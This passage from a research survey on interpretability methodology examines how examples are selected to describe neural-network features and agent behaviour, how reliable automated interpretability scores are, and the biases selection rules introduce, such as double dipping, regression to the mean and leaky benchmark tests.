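A remedy that takes less work is to choose examples from the whole range of activations, but there is more than one way to divide the range. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts, and its activations average 1 and follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values become steadily rarer. The strongest activation will be around 7.5, but nine texts in ten will be below 2.3. Ranking the texts by activation and taking four from each tenth gives 36 texts from the bottom third of the range and only four from the rest. Dividing the range into ten equal intervals avoids this, but the top three intervals together will contain only about five texts, which may be outliers or near-duplicates.

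In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) generated images for points along a direction in an image classifier, spacing the points either at equal intervals or by equal shares of the data. Judging by eye, they preferred equal intervals, because equal shares put too many points near zero. Since they generated the images, they could not run out of examples. For text, combining the strongest examples with a sample from each part of the ranking seems a sensible compromise.

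If a component has several meanings, one can group its examples and describe each group separately, as NeuronScope does for texts and SIEVE does for image crops. This could give the snow-and-dogs neuron two clear descriptions in place of one vague one. The cost is a longer explanation. According to Oikarinen and Weng, a method that describes five activation ranges separately produces 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways. They propose a weighted sum of at most ten concepts instead. The sum for the snow-and-dogs neuron begins

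2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

where each concept stands for the probability that the image shows it. On ResNet-50, the best version of this method predicted activations on new images with an average correlation of 0.38, against 0.19 for the best earlier method.

Grouping the top examples of any direction, even a random one, will probably produce coherent groups, because BERT places similar sentences close together. Each description therefore still needs to be tested on new inputs.

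The test's result also depends on how the inactive texts are chosen. Suppose a feature responds to the word "return" only in financial reports, and someone describes it as responding to "return". Randomly chosen inactive texts will seldom contain the word, so the description will pass. To expose the mistake, the test needs near-misses, such as a text about returning a library book. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through other features with similar directions, and they cite studies in which many descriptions did not distinguish between such features. This requires an additional search for similar features and a check that the near-misses are inactive.

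Researchers can also have a language model write texts that fit the description and check whether they activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 on an ordinary test, although none of the generated texts activated them. For three of the eight, the problem may be that the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature. The descriptions of the other five seem too broad, which testing with near-misses might have revealed.

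### What recent pipelines do

Recent work has adopted some of these remedies, but not consistently. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use examples from across the range of activation strengths. The pipeline of van der Ben and colleagues and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use only the strongest examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares several kinds of explanation for image features.

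| Work | Examples behind the description | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues on transcoders | 40 texts, four from each tenth | 50 active texts, five from each tenth, and 50 inactive ones |
| Delisle and Tan | Up to ten of the strongest, plus five from each quarter | Includes near-misses from similar features |
| van der Ben and colleagues | The ten strongest | For detection, strongly active texts against random inactive ones |
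| *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations* | The 50 strongest image patches | Removal of eight features, on the same 50 patches |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | The strongest images, with or without the weakest | Which of two images activates the feature more |

In the aircraft study, the researchers used activation strength, at least in part, to choose the patches, the features to inspect and the inputs for the removal test. The results could therefore look convincing even if the features did something else at lower activations. *From Activation to Intervention* also shows images with the lowest activation, for contrast. This helps a viewer see what the feature does not respond to, but leaves out the weakly active images in between, where the dogs appeared in Oikarinen and Weng's example.

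Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a checklist for such studies that covers the collection of texts, the number of examples and the rule for selecting them. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a high score applies to the whole range or only to the top.

### Are weak activations noise?

The main argument for relying on the strongest examples is that weak activations may be noise due to interference from superposition. If so, a description that ignored them would score lower on sensitivity but would more accurately capture what the feature represents.

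The evidence suggests that the strongest examples show what a component represents for some features but not others. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted learned features into five groups by how accurately one could recognise their activating examples. In the best group, accuracy stayed high from the strongest activations to the weakest, while in the others it fell sharply. The weak activations of the best features therefore seem to have the same meaning as the strong ones, so the strongest examples should be enough to show what those features represent.

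Paulo and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which are similar but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Descriptions of transcoder features stayed accurate at weaker activations than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features did. Both tools were applied to the same model, which suggests that at least some of the weak activations that seemed meaningless result from how the sparse autoencoder divides up the model's activity.

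Weak activations can also follow a pattern of their own. The feature that responded to "buffer" was weakly active on "buff" and "Buffy" too, and the description that included these words predicted the feature's activations on new texts much better. Random interference would not be so predictable. These weak activations might still count as errors if the rest of the network uses the feature for "buffer", but an accurate description would have to mention them.

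### Do strong activations account for most of the effect?

A component's strong activations could also matter more because they influence the model's output more. Oikarinen and Weng measured this by setting each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recording how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images.

| Images, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
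| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 77% |

Each of the top 100 images had nearly eight times the average impact, but such strong activations are too rare to account for much of the total. The shares are close to those expected if activations followed the exponential distribution described earlier and impact were proportional to activation. If impact grew with the square of the activation, the top tenth would account for about 60% of the total impact instead of a third.

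These figures may exaggerate the role of weak activations, because the calculation ignores whether each change helped or harmed the network. Thousands of tiny changes add up to a large total even if the helpful and harmful ones would cancel out. The figures also describe neurons in an image classifier, which may be slightly active on most images. A learned feature in a language model is inactive on nearly all texts, so its effect comes from a much smaller set of inputs.

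Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with those predicted from its description and measured how much of the neuron's effect this preserved. A score of 0 means the predictions did no better than a constant average value, and 1 means they matched the real activations perfectly. Earlier methods, which mostly describe the strongest activations, scored about 0.02 at best. Their method, which describes the whole range of activations, scored 0.07. Covering the whole range helped, but both kinds of description preserved little of the neurons' effect.

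For some features, choosing between strong and weak examples may make little difference. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a language model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. Describing its effect on the output would be more useful than any selection of inputs.

Removing a component's activations one range at a time could help settle whether its strongest examples show what it represents. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which suppressing a neuron only within the range of activations associated with one concept did less damage to other concepts than suppressing the neuron completely. This suggests that different ranges can serve different functions. To show that weak activations are noise, researchers would need to find that removing them has no consistent effect on the output, and that no description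 predicts them on new texts better than it would predict the activations of a random direction.

Removing features can also mislead. Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged GPT-2 had no counterpart when they trained the sparse autoencoder again, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many features in the first group partly cancelled each other out, so removing one left the effects of the others less offset. The experiment would have to check that the effects also appear with a second autoencoder.

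## Whether automated selection improves on random choice

A rule for choosing inputs takes computing time and introduces its own biases, whether it selects the strongest examples, a representative set or the moments with the highest stakes. Random selection takes almost no computing time and favours only common inputs. A rule is therefore worth using only if people learn more from the inputs it selects than from the same number of random ones.

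To test this, researchers have to change the selection rule and keep everything else the same: the model, the candidate pool, the budget, the attribution method and the question that participants answer. Let q(V) be the share of participants who answer correctly after seeing a set of inputs V. The benefit of a rule S is then

gain = q(S(f, X, B)) − average of q(R) over random sets R of B inputs

The comparison uses an average over random sets because a single set can be lucky or unlucky. If 2% of images have a watermark, 18% of random sets of ten contain at least one watermarked image. A researcher who compared a selection rule with only one random set would be using either an unusually strong baseline or one that could not reveal the watermark.

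Many experiments also want to know whether attribution helps, and whether it helps more when someone has chosen the inputs well. For this they need four groups of participants:

| | Without attribution | With attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | a | b |
| Selected inputs | c | d |

Each letter is the share of correct answers in one group. The effect of selection is c − a without attribution and d − b with it. If these two differ, the methods interact. Comparing only d with a cannot show which method caused the difference.

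This two-by-two design needs many participants. If about 70% of participants answer correctly and each answers one question, then with 100 people per group, a difference between two groups must be about 13 percentage points to be two standard errors from zero, and an interaction must be about 18. With 40 people per group, these thresholds rise to 20 and 29. Asking each person several questions helps, but most of the studies below could have missed a moderate benefit.

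### Submodular pick against random pick

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick, their algorithm for choosing inputs that cover the words that matter to a model, in three ways. In the first test, which used simulated users, they added ten meaningless features to product reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of the training examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could gain accuracy by relying on them. In the test data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of both classes, which made it useless.

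Ribeiro and colleagues then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated user looked at B explanations from the validation set and distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them. It counted how many of each forest's predictions depended on the distrusted features and chose the forest with fewer. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest most often. Its lead over LIME with random pick was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

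One would expect that pattern from the set-up. A given artificial feature appears in about 15% of the reviews, so ten random reviews have an 80% chance of including it and twenty have a 96% chance. Random choice therefore quickly catches up with submodular pick as more reviews are shown. The experiment supports submodular pick when the user sees few reviews and the flaw is fairly common, but the result could differ for a flaw that affects 2% of inputs. Real people also overlook suspicious features, which the simulated user never does.

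For the test on people, the researchers trained two versions of a classifier on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. They trained one on the original posts, including the uninformative headers, and the other on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading words. The original version was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

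Participants recruited online saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with six words highlighted in each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Of the four groups of 100, two saw documents chosen by submodular pick and two saw random ones. Within each pair, one group saw LIME's explanations and the other saw those of a simpler greedy method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. All four groups were good at finding the better classifier. Submodular pick improved on random pick with both attribution methods, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe the improvement as large. LIME also improved on the greedy method with both selection rules.

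The experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is still one of the clearest tests of a selection rule, because the paired groups differ only in the rule. But Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that it had no significance tests and no group that worked without explanations. The missing group matters for selection as well as for LIME, because submodular pick chooses documents by their explanations, and it would be useful to know whether those documents also help someone who reads only the text.

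The flaw was again common. If the header word "Posting" appeared in the documents as often as in the training posts, at least one of six random documents would contain it 77% of the time, and other header words gave participants more chances to notice the flaw. Submodular pick's success is encouraging because random choice left little room for improvement. For a rare flaw, its advantage could be much larger or could disappear, depending on whether the chosen documents include the rare word.

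In the third test, people tried to repair the worse classifier. Each saw ten explained documents and marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten people did this in the first round. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the 50 that followed, which gave 250 final classifiers. Over the three rounds, people removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random pick.

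The number of words deleted is a weak measure of success, because submodular pick shows people a wider range of words, so they can delete more. Accuracy on the unseen web pages is a better measure, and the classifiers repaired with submodular pick did better on that too. People also largely agreed on which words to choose. At least half of the users chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68. But the 250 classifiers are not independent results, because each starts from the deletions made by one of the first ten people.

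### Policy summaries with and without explanations

Researchers have run more tests of this kind on agents. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) summarises two experiments that Amir and Amir ran on HIGHLIGHTS, which shows clips of the states where an agent's choice of action matters most. Participants watched summaries of two Ms. Pac-Man agents, from a set of three trained for different lengths of time, and said which one played better.

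In the first experiment, 40 people each made nine comparisons, judging every pair of agents from HIGHLIGHTS summaries, from clips drawn at random from the agent's play, and from the first clips recorded. A further 48 people compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS, random clips and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids similar clips. Both versions of HIGHLIGHTS led to significantly more correct answers than the baselines, and people said they preferred them. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had a further advantage on the pair of agents closest in skill. Because each participant used every type of summary in their experiment, differences between people could not distort the comparison, and the results were more precise than separate groups of the same total size would have given.

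However, the task suited the method. Better and worse Pac-Man players differ largely in how they handle ghosts, and HIGHLIGHTS selects moments when a mistake would have serious consequences. The result does not apply to an agent like Sequeira and Gervasio's cautious Frogger player, which lost most of its lives by hesitating until it ran out of moves.

In a study by Huang and colleagues, as described by Sequeira and Gervasio, participants saw critical states from two agents that played Pong, one of which had trained for much longer. They then said whether they trusted each agent and whether they would take over from it in a series of new states. Seeing critical states led participants to trust each agent about as much as its performance deserved. The decision to take over is a more informative measure than a rating of trust because it can be right or wrong.

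Huber and colleagues combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps to compare the benefit of choosing states well with the benefit of explaining them. Before showing the maps to people, they tested them by replacing the weights in the agent's network with random values, layer by layer from the output, which should change any map that reflects what the network has learned. The maps depended on the network's weights, but not enough on its last layers to distinguish well between possible actions. A viewer could therefore see where the agent was looking, but not why it preferred going left to going right.

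Septon, Huber and colleagues, who continued this work in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, say the saliency maps did little to improve people's understanding. They suggest that laypeople struggle to infer an agent's reasons from where it attends, and that a map is hard to follow in a moving video. The study is therefore evidence against these maps in this format. A better attribution method might have reversed the result, because a two-by-two experiment compares one selection rule with one explanation.

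For their own study, Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with *reward decomposition*. An agent that earns several kinds of reward can learn a separate Q-value for each kind c and choose its actions by the sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A bar chart of the separate values shows, for example, that a car is changing lanes because of the reward predicted for changing lanes, not the reward predicted for going faster. This method divides the value among kinds of reward rather than input features, so it is not strictly attribution, but it serves the same purpose in the experiment because it explains one decision at a time.

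The researchers trained four agents to drive on a motorway and three to play Pacman, each with different priorities. Participants had to work out these priorities, such as whether a car gave more weight to speed, to staying in the right-hand lane, or to neither. After excluding people who failed an attention check or rushed, the researchers had 127 participants in the driving study and 159 in the Pacman study. One group saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, one saw random states, and two more saw the same kinds of states with reward decomposition. The researchers made ten random summaries for driving and five for Pacman so that a single unusually good or bad one would not decide the result.

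Without reward decomposition, states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS did better than random ones in Pacman (p = 0.002), but the driving study showed no significant difference. With reward decomposition, the choice of states made no significant difference in either game. Reward decomposition helped in both games, however the states were chosen.

Two individual questions give an idea of the sizes involved. The table shows the share of participants who answered correctly.

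| Question | Random | HIGHLIGHTS | Random, with decomposition | HIGHLIGHTS, with decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this car prefer speed to changing lanes? | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Does this Pacman prefer blue ghosts to normal pills? | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

For the car, reward decomposition adds 26 points with random states and 29 with states selected by HIGHLIGHTS, while selection adds only 8 points without decomposition and 11 with it. For Pacman, selection adds 18 points without decomposition and 11 with it, while decomposition adds 8 points with random states and 1 with selected states. These questions are not typical, because Septon and colleagues chose them as cases where the agent's preferences were close and selection seemed to help. The margins of error are also wide, and the 55% for the car could plausibly be anything from 41% to 69%.

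The groups with reward decomposition saw still images, because a bar chart takes time to read, while the other groups saw videos. The measured benefit of decomposition therefore includes any effect of seeing stills instead of videos. The comparison between HIGHLIGHTS and random states does not have this problem, because both appeared in the same format within each pair.

Septon and colleagues offer two reasons why selection mattered less here than in earlier work. First, participants had to name the agent's priorities, which they could nearly read off the reward decomposition bars alone. Second, behaviour on the motorway may vary too little for selected moments to reveal much more than random ones. Selection should help most where behaviour varies and revealing moments are rare, but experiments are also hardest to run in those settings.

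Participants who saw reward decomposition with HIGHLIGHTS videos gave clearly better answers than those who saw the videos alone, but they were no more confident and hardly more satisfied. Asking participants only whether they found a summary useful would have missed the study's largest effect.

### How much attribution adds when the inputs stay the same

The opposite experiment fixes the inputs and changes only the attribution. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw the same 12 examples of the classifier's earlier decisions. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, and half, chosen independently, saw the classifier's numerical scores.

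Participants correctly predicted the classifier's output 60.7% of the time with saliency maps and 55.1% without them (p = 0.045), or 8.5 versus 7.7 correct answers over 14 photographs. The maps drew people's attention to particular features the classifier was sensitive to, but this seldom enabled them to predict what it would do with a new image.

The examples were training images that an algorithm chose because the network represented them as similar to the photograph in question. The researchers fixed the mixture at six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Saliency maps might add more to worse examples, or these examples might have been too poor for any map to help. A group shown random examples would have settled the question. In pilot studies, people who were shown too many examples tended to look at only a random few, which can turn a careful selection back into a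 random one, so the researchers compromised on twelve.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar test with a Pacman agent. Some participants saw maps of the objects that influenced the agent and others saw plain screenshots. On average, the two groups predicted its moves about equally well, but the results varied widely across the ten test scenarios, with maps helping more in some and screenshots in others. The paper suggests finding out which situations people can already predict from a screenshot, so that maps can be used where they would help.

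This amounts to a rule of explaining the inputs on which a viewer's own guess would be wrong. It resembles the approach of Lage and colleagues, who choose states according to what a viewer would infer from them. It also means that the measured benefit of an attribution method depends on the test inputs, so a researcher could make the same method look useful or useless by choosing different ones.

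*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested saliency maps on inputs that suit attribution very well. Thirty-one students watched videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of which had learned to depend on "hint pixels" on the screen. After the plain videos, 67.7% of the students thought this agent was mainly following the ball, and after the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. The cue was already visible in the plain videos, so the students only needed something to point it out. As in the husky experiment, though, all the students saw the version without maps first, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice.

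These numbers don't establish whether selection matters more or less than attribution, because the tasks differ and in most of the studies someone had already chosen the inputs well before measuring what attribution added. The models are also old and small by current standards. The text classifiers are of a type that predates deep learning, the image classifier was deliberately not state of the art, and the agents play simple games. Most participants were online workers with no background in machine learning, who may use examples differently from a developer who knows the model and has a week to study it.

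### Machine scoring and the luck of the draw

Tests on people are too slow for the thousands of learned features in a language model, so researchers compare selection rules by automated interpretability scores, changing only the examples used to write each description. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, random examples did slightly better on detection than the examples that activated the feature most strongly. But the random examples were drawn only from texts on which the feature was active. A random draw from all the texts would usually include none that activate the feature, so outperforming it would be weak evidence that a selection rule is good.

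Such comparisons are only as good as the scores. If a feature's score depends heavily on which ten texts happened to come up, a difference between two selection rules may be luck. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

σ²_between is the variance among the features' true average scores, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's score when one repeats the measurement. Suppose the features' averages have a standard deviation of 0.2. If repeated scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, and the scores mostly reflect real differences between features. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the ICC is 0.2 and most of what one sees is noise. By the usual convention, values of at least 0.75 are good and values below 0.5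 are poor.

Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring several times while changing one part of the procedure. To vary the random draw, they took ten texts at random from the 100 that activated a feature most, and did this five times. They also changed the collection of texts, the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description. The table gives the ICCs for Pythia-160M, a small language model. Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Purity measures whether the texts with high activations are the ones that fit the description.

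| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description hardly affects its simulation or detection score, so these scores depend on its meaning. Drawing new texts changes the scores almost completely. One learned feature received nearly the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the descriptions were practically identical, the spread in simulation scores must have come from the test texts.

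They also divided the total variance of the scores among the parts of the procedure. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, they attribute 59% to the random draw and less than 7% to the architecture of the sparse autoencoder, which is usually what researchers want to compare. Their detailed table gives 50% and 2% instead. With either set of figures, if researchers compare two architectures using a single draw, any difference they find may come from the draw.

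There is reason to doubt that luck alone produced such a large share. In van der Ben and colleagues' equation, each draw has the same effect on every feature, so the 50% or 59% reflects how much the average score across all features varied between draws. On Pythia-160M, the five averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If each feature's texts were an independent random sample, an average over 239 features should vary by only about 0.02.

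On Apertus-8B, a much larger model, the averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, which puts the draws in the same order. Two unrelated sets of five would have the same order by chance once in 120 times. The draws also rank the same way by purity score in both models, with averages that differ by no more than 0.025. Something seems to have affected all features alike. The program may have reused the same random seeds, so that each draw took texts from the same places in every feature's ranking and presented them in the same order. If the scoring model tends to give higher scores to texts near the start of a list, all the scores would then rise or fall together. Such a shift also counts as variation within each feature, which lowers the ICC and can make the estimate negative.

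The features' rankings also changed between draws, which a shift that affected every feature equally could not cause. Two unrelated lists of ten features, chosen from 239, would share 0.4 features on average. The ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped by slightly less than that for simulation, by just under one feature for detection, and by between two and three for fuzzing. A researcher who selected the ten best-explained features for further study would have chosen mostly different ones after another draw.

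Repeating the draw and averaging the scores helps if the features really differ. Averaging over m draws reduces σ²_within to σ²_within/m. Starting from the detection ICC of 0.18, five draws would raise it to about 0.5 and 14 draws to about 0.75. For simulation and purity, the estimated ICC is zero or below, so by this formula no number of draws would be enough. Those scores would need larger test sets or a correction for whatever moved the averages.

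Comparing selection rules mainly requires reliable averages over many features, and these averages can be reliable even when the scores of individual features are not. Across the five draws, the average detection score ranged from 0.611 to 0.629 on Pythia-160M and from 0.599 to 0.604 on Apertus-8B. The gap of 0.02 that Paulo and colleagues found between random and strongest examples is therefore close to the difference a new draw can make on the smaller model. Their averages may well vary less, because they used 40 examples per description and 100 active texts per test. Simulation scores are much less reliable, and differences between draws like these could make either of two selection rules appear better by a wide margin.

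### What a convincing test would require

Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring with several draws before interpreting such scores. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the top-ranked features should be at least twice what chance would produce. They also ask researchers to report the number of draws and, if there was only one, to acknowledge that limitation. For Pythia-160M, detection narrowly meets the overlap threshold but fails the ICC threshold.

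The same discipline would improve the tests on people. Researchers should compare a selection rule with several random summaries, as Septon and colleagues did, because the result of a comparison with only one depends on which examples it happens to contain. They should also tune the rule on different models from those in the test. When Huber and colleagues applied HIGHLIGHTS to the Atari version of Pacman, they found that the original measure of importance worked poorly and replaced it. This was sensible, but random choice has no settings to tune, so tuning a rule on the agents in the experiment gives it an advantage that it may not have with other agents.

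Tests also need flaws of known and varied frequency. The header words in the newsgroup posts and the Pacman agent's preference for pills are both common. Randomly chosen inputs will often show flaws this common, so a selection rule can show only a modest gain. Casper and colleagues' planted faults, which affected about one training image in 3,000, would be a much harder test of selection.

A gain in percentage points is also difficult to weigh against the computing time a selection rule needs. The number of random inputs needed to match the rule may be a clearer measure. Suppose a watermark appears in 2% of images, and ten images selected by the rule reveal it in 70% of trials. Random choice would need 60 images to match this, so the rule saves someone from looking at 50. At the 22 seconds per document that Ribeiro and colleagues' participants took, that is about 18 minutes. If the rule first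 requires a week of running LIME on a thousand images, looking at 60 random ones is the better choice. If the flaw affects one image in 10,000 and the rule still finds it 70% of the time, random choice would need about 12,000 images, or more than 70 hours of looking.

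## How automated selection can mislead

An automated selection rule ranks inputs by some estimate. If the estimate is wrong in the same situations as the model, the rule may systematically leave out the inputs that a developer most needs to see. A random sample can also miss a flaw, but only by chance. People can add further bias when they choose the rule or decide which of its results to publish.

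### Errors that the rule repeats

HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods rank states by the agent's own Q-values. In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot reaches a crossing as a cyclist approaches from behind a parked van, a situation that never came up in training.

| Action | Agent's estimate of future reward | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 7.0 | 8 |
| Steer around the van | 7.0 | 2 |
| Carry on | 7.1 | −10 |

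HIGHLIGHTS gives the crossing an importance of 7.1 − 7.0 = 0.1, although the true difference between the best and worst actions is 18. Hundreds of harmless states will score higher, so the summary never shows the crossing, and the robot drives into the cyclist. A rule that selects uncertain states would rank the crossing highly, but it would also rank an empty pavement highly when all three actions there are equally good.

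Rupprecht and colleagues trained a driving agent that comes close to a real example. Their search for its low-reward states showed none of the collisions it later caused, though their image generator may have been part of the reason.

A different formula would not help much, because the mistake is in the Q-values. A developer with a simulator can take random states, force the agent to try each action, and record the rewards that follow. Trying three actions ten times each in 1,000 states takes 30,000 runs. Even with ten runs per action, if the total reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, the best and worst of three equally good actions will appear to differ by about 2.7 on average, so only larger gaps deserve attention. Nobody can force the dangerous action on a real road, so a second agent, trained differently, may be the best check available. DISAGREEMENTS would rank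 the crossing highly if the second agent braked and expected a bad outcome from carrying on, but two agents trained in the same simulator could easily share the error.

Rules that group inputs by their saliency maps can also mislead. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all of a model's parameters with random values, and many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector. Clustering such maps would sort photographs by their outlines, and a developer could mistake the clusters for the model's strategies.

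A researcher can test whether a selection reflects the model or just the photographs by running the same rule on a copy of the model with random parameters. Two unrelated selections of ten images from a pool of 1,000 share 0.1 images on average. If the rule selects six of the same images for the trained and randomised models, the selection mostly reflects the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for interpretability findings in general and notes that they need not take much computation. The probability that a finding would by chance be stronger in the trained model than in each of 20 randomised ones is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

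### Scores that shrink on a second measurement

Suppose someone scores many components once and picks those with the highest scores. Some of them really are better than the rest, and some had a lucky measurement. If true scores and noise both follow normal distributions, the score to expect from a second measurement is

μ + r × (first score − μ)

where μ is the average over all components, and r is the intraclass correlation coefficient from the previous section. Take 1,000 learned features whose true scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let measurement noise have the same standard deviation, so that r is 0.5. The ten highest first scores will average about 0.87. Measured again on fresh texts, the same ten features will average about 0.69. They are still better than average, but by only half as much as the first measurement suggested. With the coefficient of 0.18 that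 van der Ben and colleagues found for detection scores, less than a fifth of the lead would remain.

Regression to the mean affects what people infer from a list of top-activating examples, such as the description of beards that SIEVE rejected after testing it on new images. It doesn't affect the list itself, because running a model on the same sentence again normally gives the same activation.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes how a model that predicts the outcomes of decisions can have a small average error even if it is badly wrong in a rarely visited region. Someone who picks the option with the highest prediction is then likely to choose one from that region. By the same reasoning, a summary that uses Q-values to select states may fill some of its limited space with states where the agent overestimates the stakes, and leave out dangers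 it underestimates.

Neuroscientists call the general mistake double dipping, which *Mass-Univariate Hypothesis Testing on MEEG Data using Cross-Validation* (2014) defines as using the same data to select something and then to analyse it. In one brain imaging example, Just and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise suicidal ideation from the brain's responses to words, using selected words and selected brain regions. *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (2021) repeated the analysis with fewer of these selections. Accuracy was 65% with the selected words and all regions, and 59% with all words and the selected regions. With all words and all regions that gave stable responses, the classifier did no better than chance.

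Searching through many components creates the same risk even if each test is sound. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper reports a similar result in a BERT model with random parameters, where some activation patterns correlated with whether film reviews were positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 10,000 irrelevant neurons at that level will produce about 500 false positives. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests removes nearly all of them.

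A selection can also hold up when tested again and still be partly arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a small group of neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a language model making things up. A classifier with a penalty on the number of neurons can find such a group. If two neurons carry almost the same signal, the penalty favours keeping only one, and the choice between them may be arbitrary. When retested, the chosen neurons detected hallucinations at least as well as originally reported, and intervening on them had more effect than intervening on random neurons. These results support the claim that the neurons matter, but not the claim that hallucination is located in them alone. Testing the stronger claim would require repeating the selection on other datasets and counting how many neurons recur.

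The usual safeguard is to select on one part of the pool and measure on another. This leaves enough examples of common behaviour but few of rare behaviour. If a feature is active on only 20 texts, an even split puts ten in each part. A random split also cannot show when a description holds only for one kind of text, a problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends testing explanations on inputs from a different distribution.

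### Test examples that give away the answer

Fresh inputs don't help if the way they are selected and cropped reveals the right answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this problem in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, which check whether the marked words in a text fit a feature's description.

The texts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and cut around the strongest activation, so in 91% of them the peak is on the ninth token. The program marks the most active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. In texts that do not activate the feature, it marks tokens at positions unrelated to any peak. One can therefore score well by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the description or the text. Over 500 features, this rule reached 98% on the average of sensitivity and specificity, compared with 84% for the language models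 that read the descriptions.

The stored tests do not show which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code. If the marks in inactive texts were at random positions, the rule would score 88%, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. But a rule that uses only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 97%.

Chen also derives a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of the marks in active and inactive texts. Then

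score ≤ ½ × (1 + TV(P₊, P₋))

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a rule can use only whether the ninth token has a mark, and it has one in 90% of active texts and 10% of inactive ones. The distance is 0.8 and the limit is 90%. If the program gave both groups the same distribution of marks, no rule based on marks alone could beat 50%.

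A high score on this test is weak evidence that a model understood the description, although this doesn't prove that the language models exploited the marks. In the few cases where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each model, they seldom gave that answer. A better test cuts texts at random points and repeats the scoring with descriptions shuffled between features. On such texts, the scores were modest but did depend on the descriptions. One commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it used the right descriptions and 0.01 when it used shuffled ones. An open model scored 0.19 and 0.02.

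### Publishing only the successes

Researchers introduce much of the bias in interpretability research after the analysis, when they decide what to show. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They worry that it leads people to overestimate methods and steers research towards methods that work only on simple parts of a network. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers introducing an explanation method offered only individual examples as evidence.

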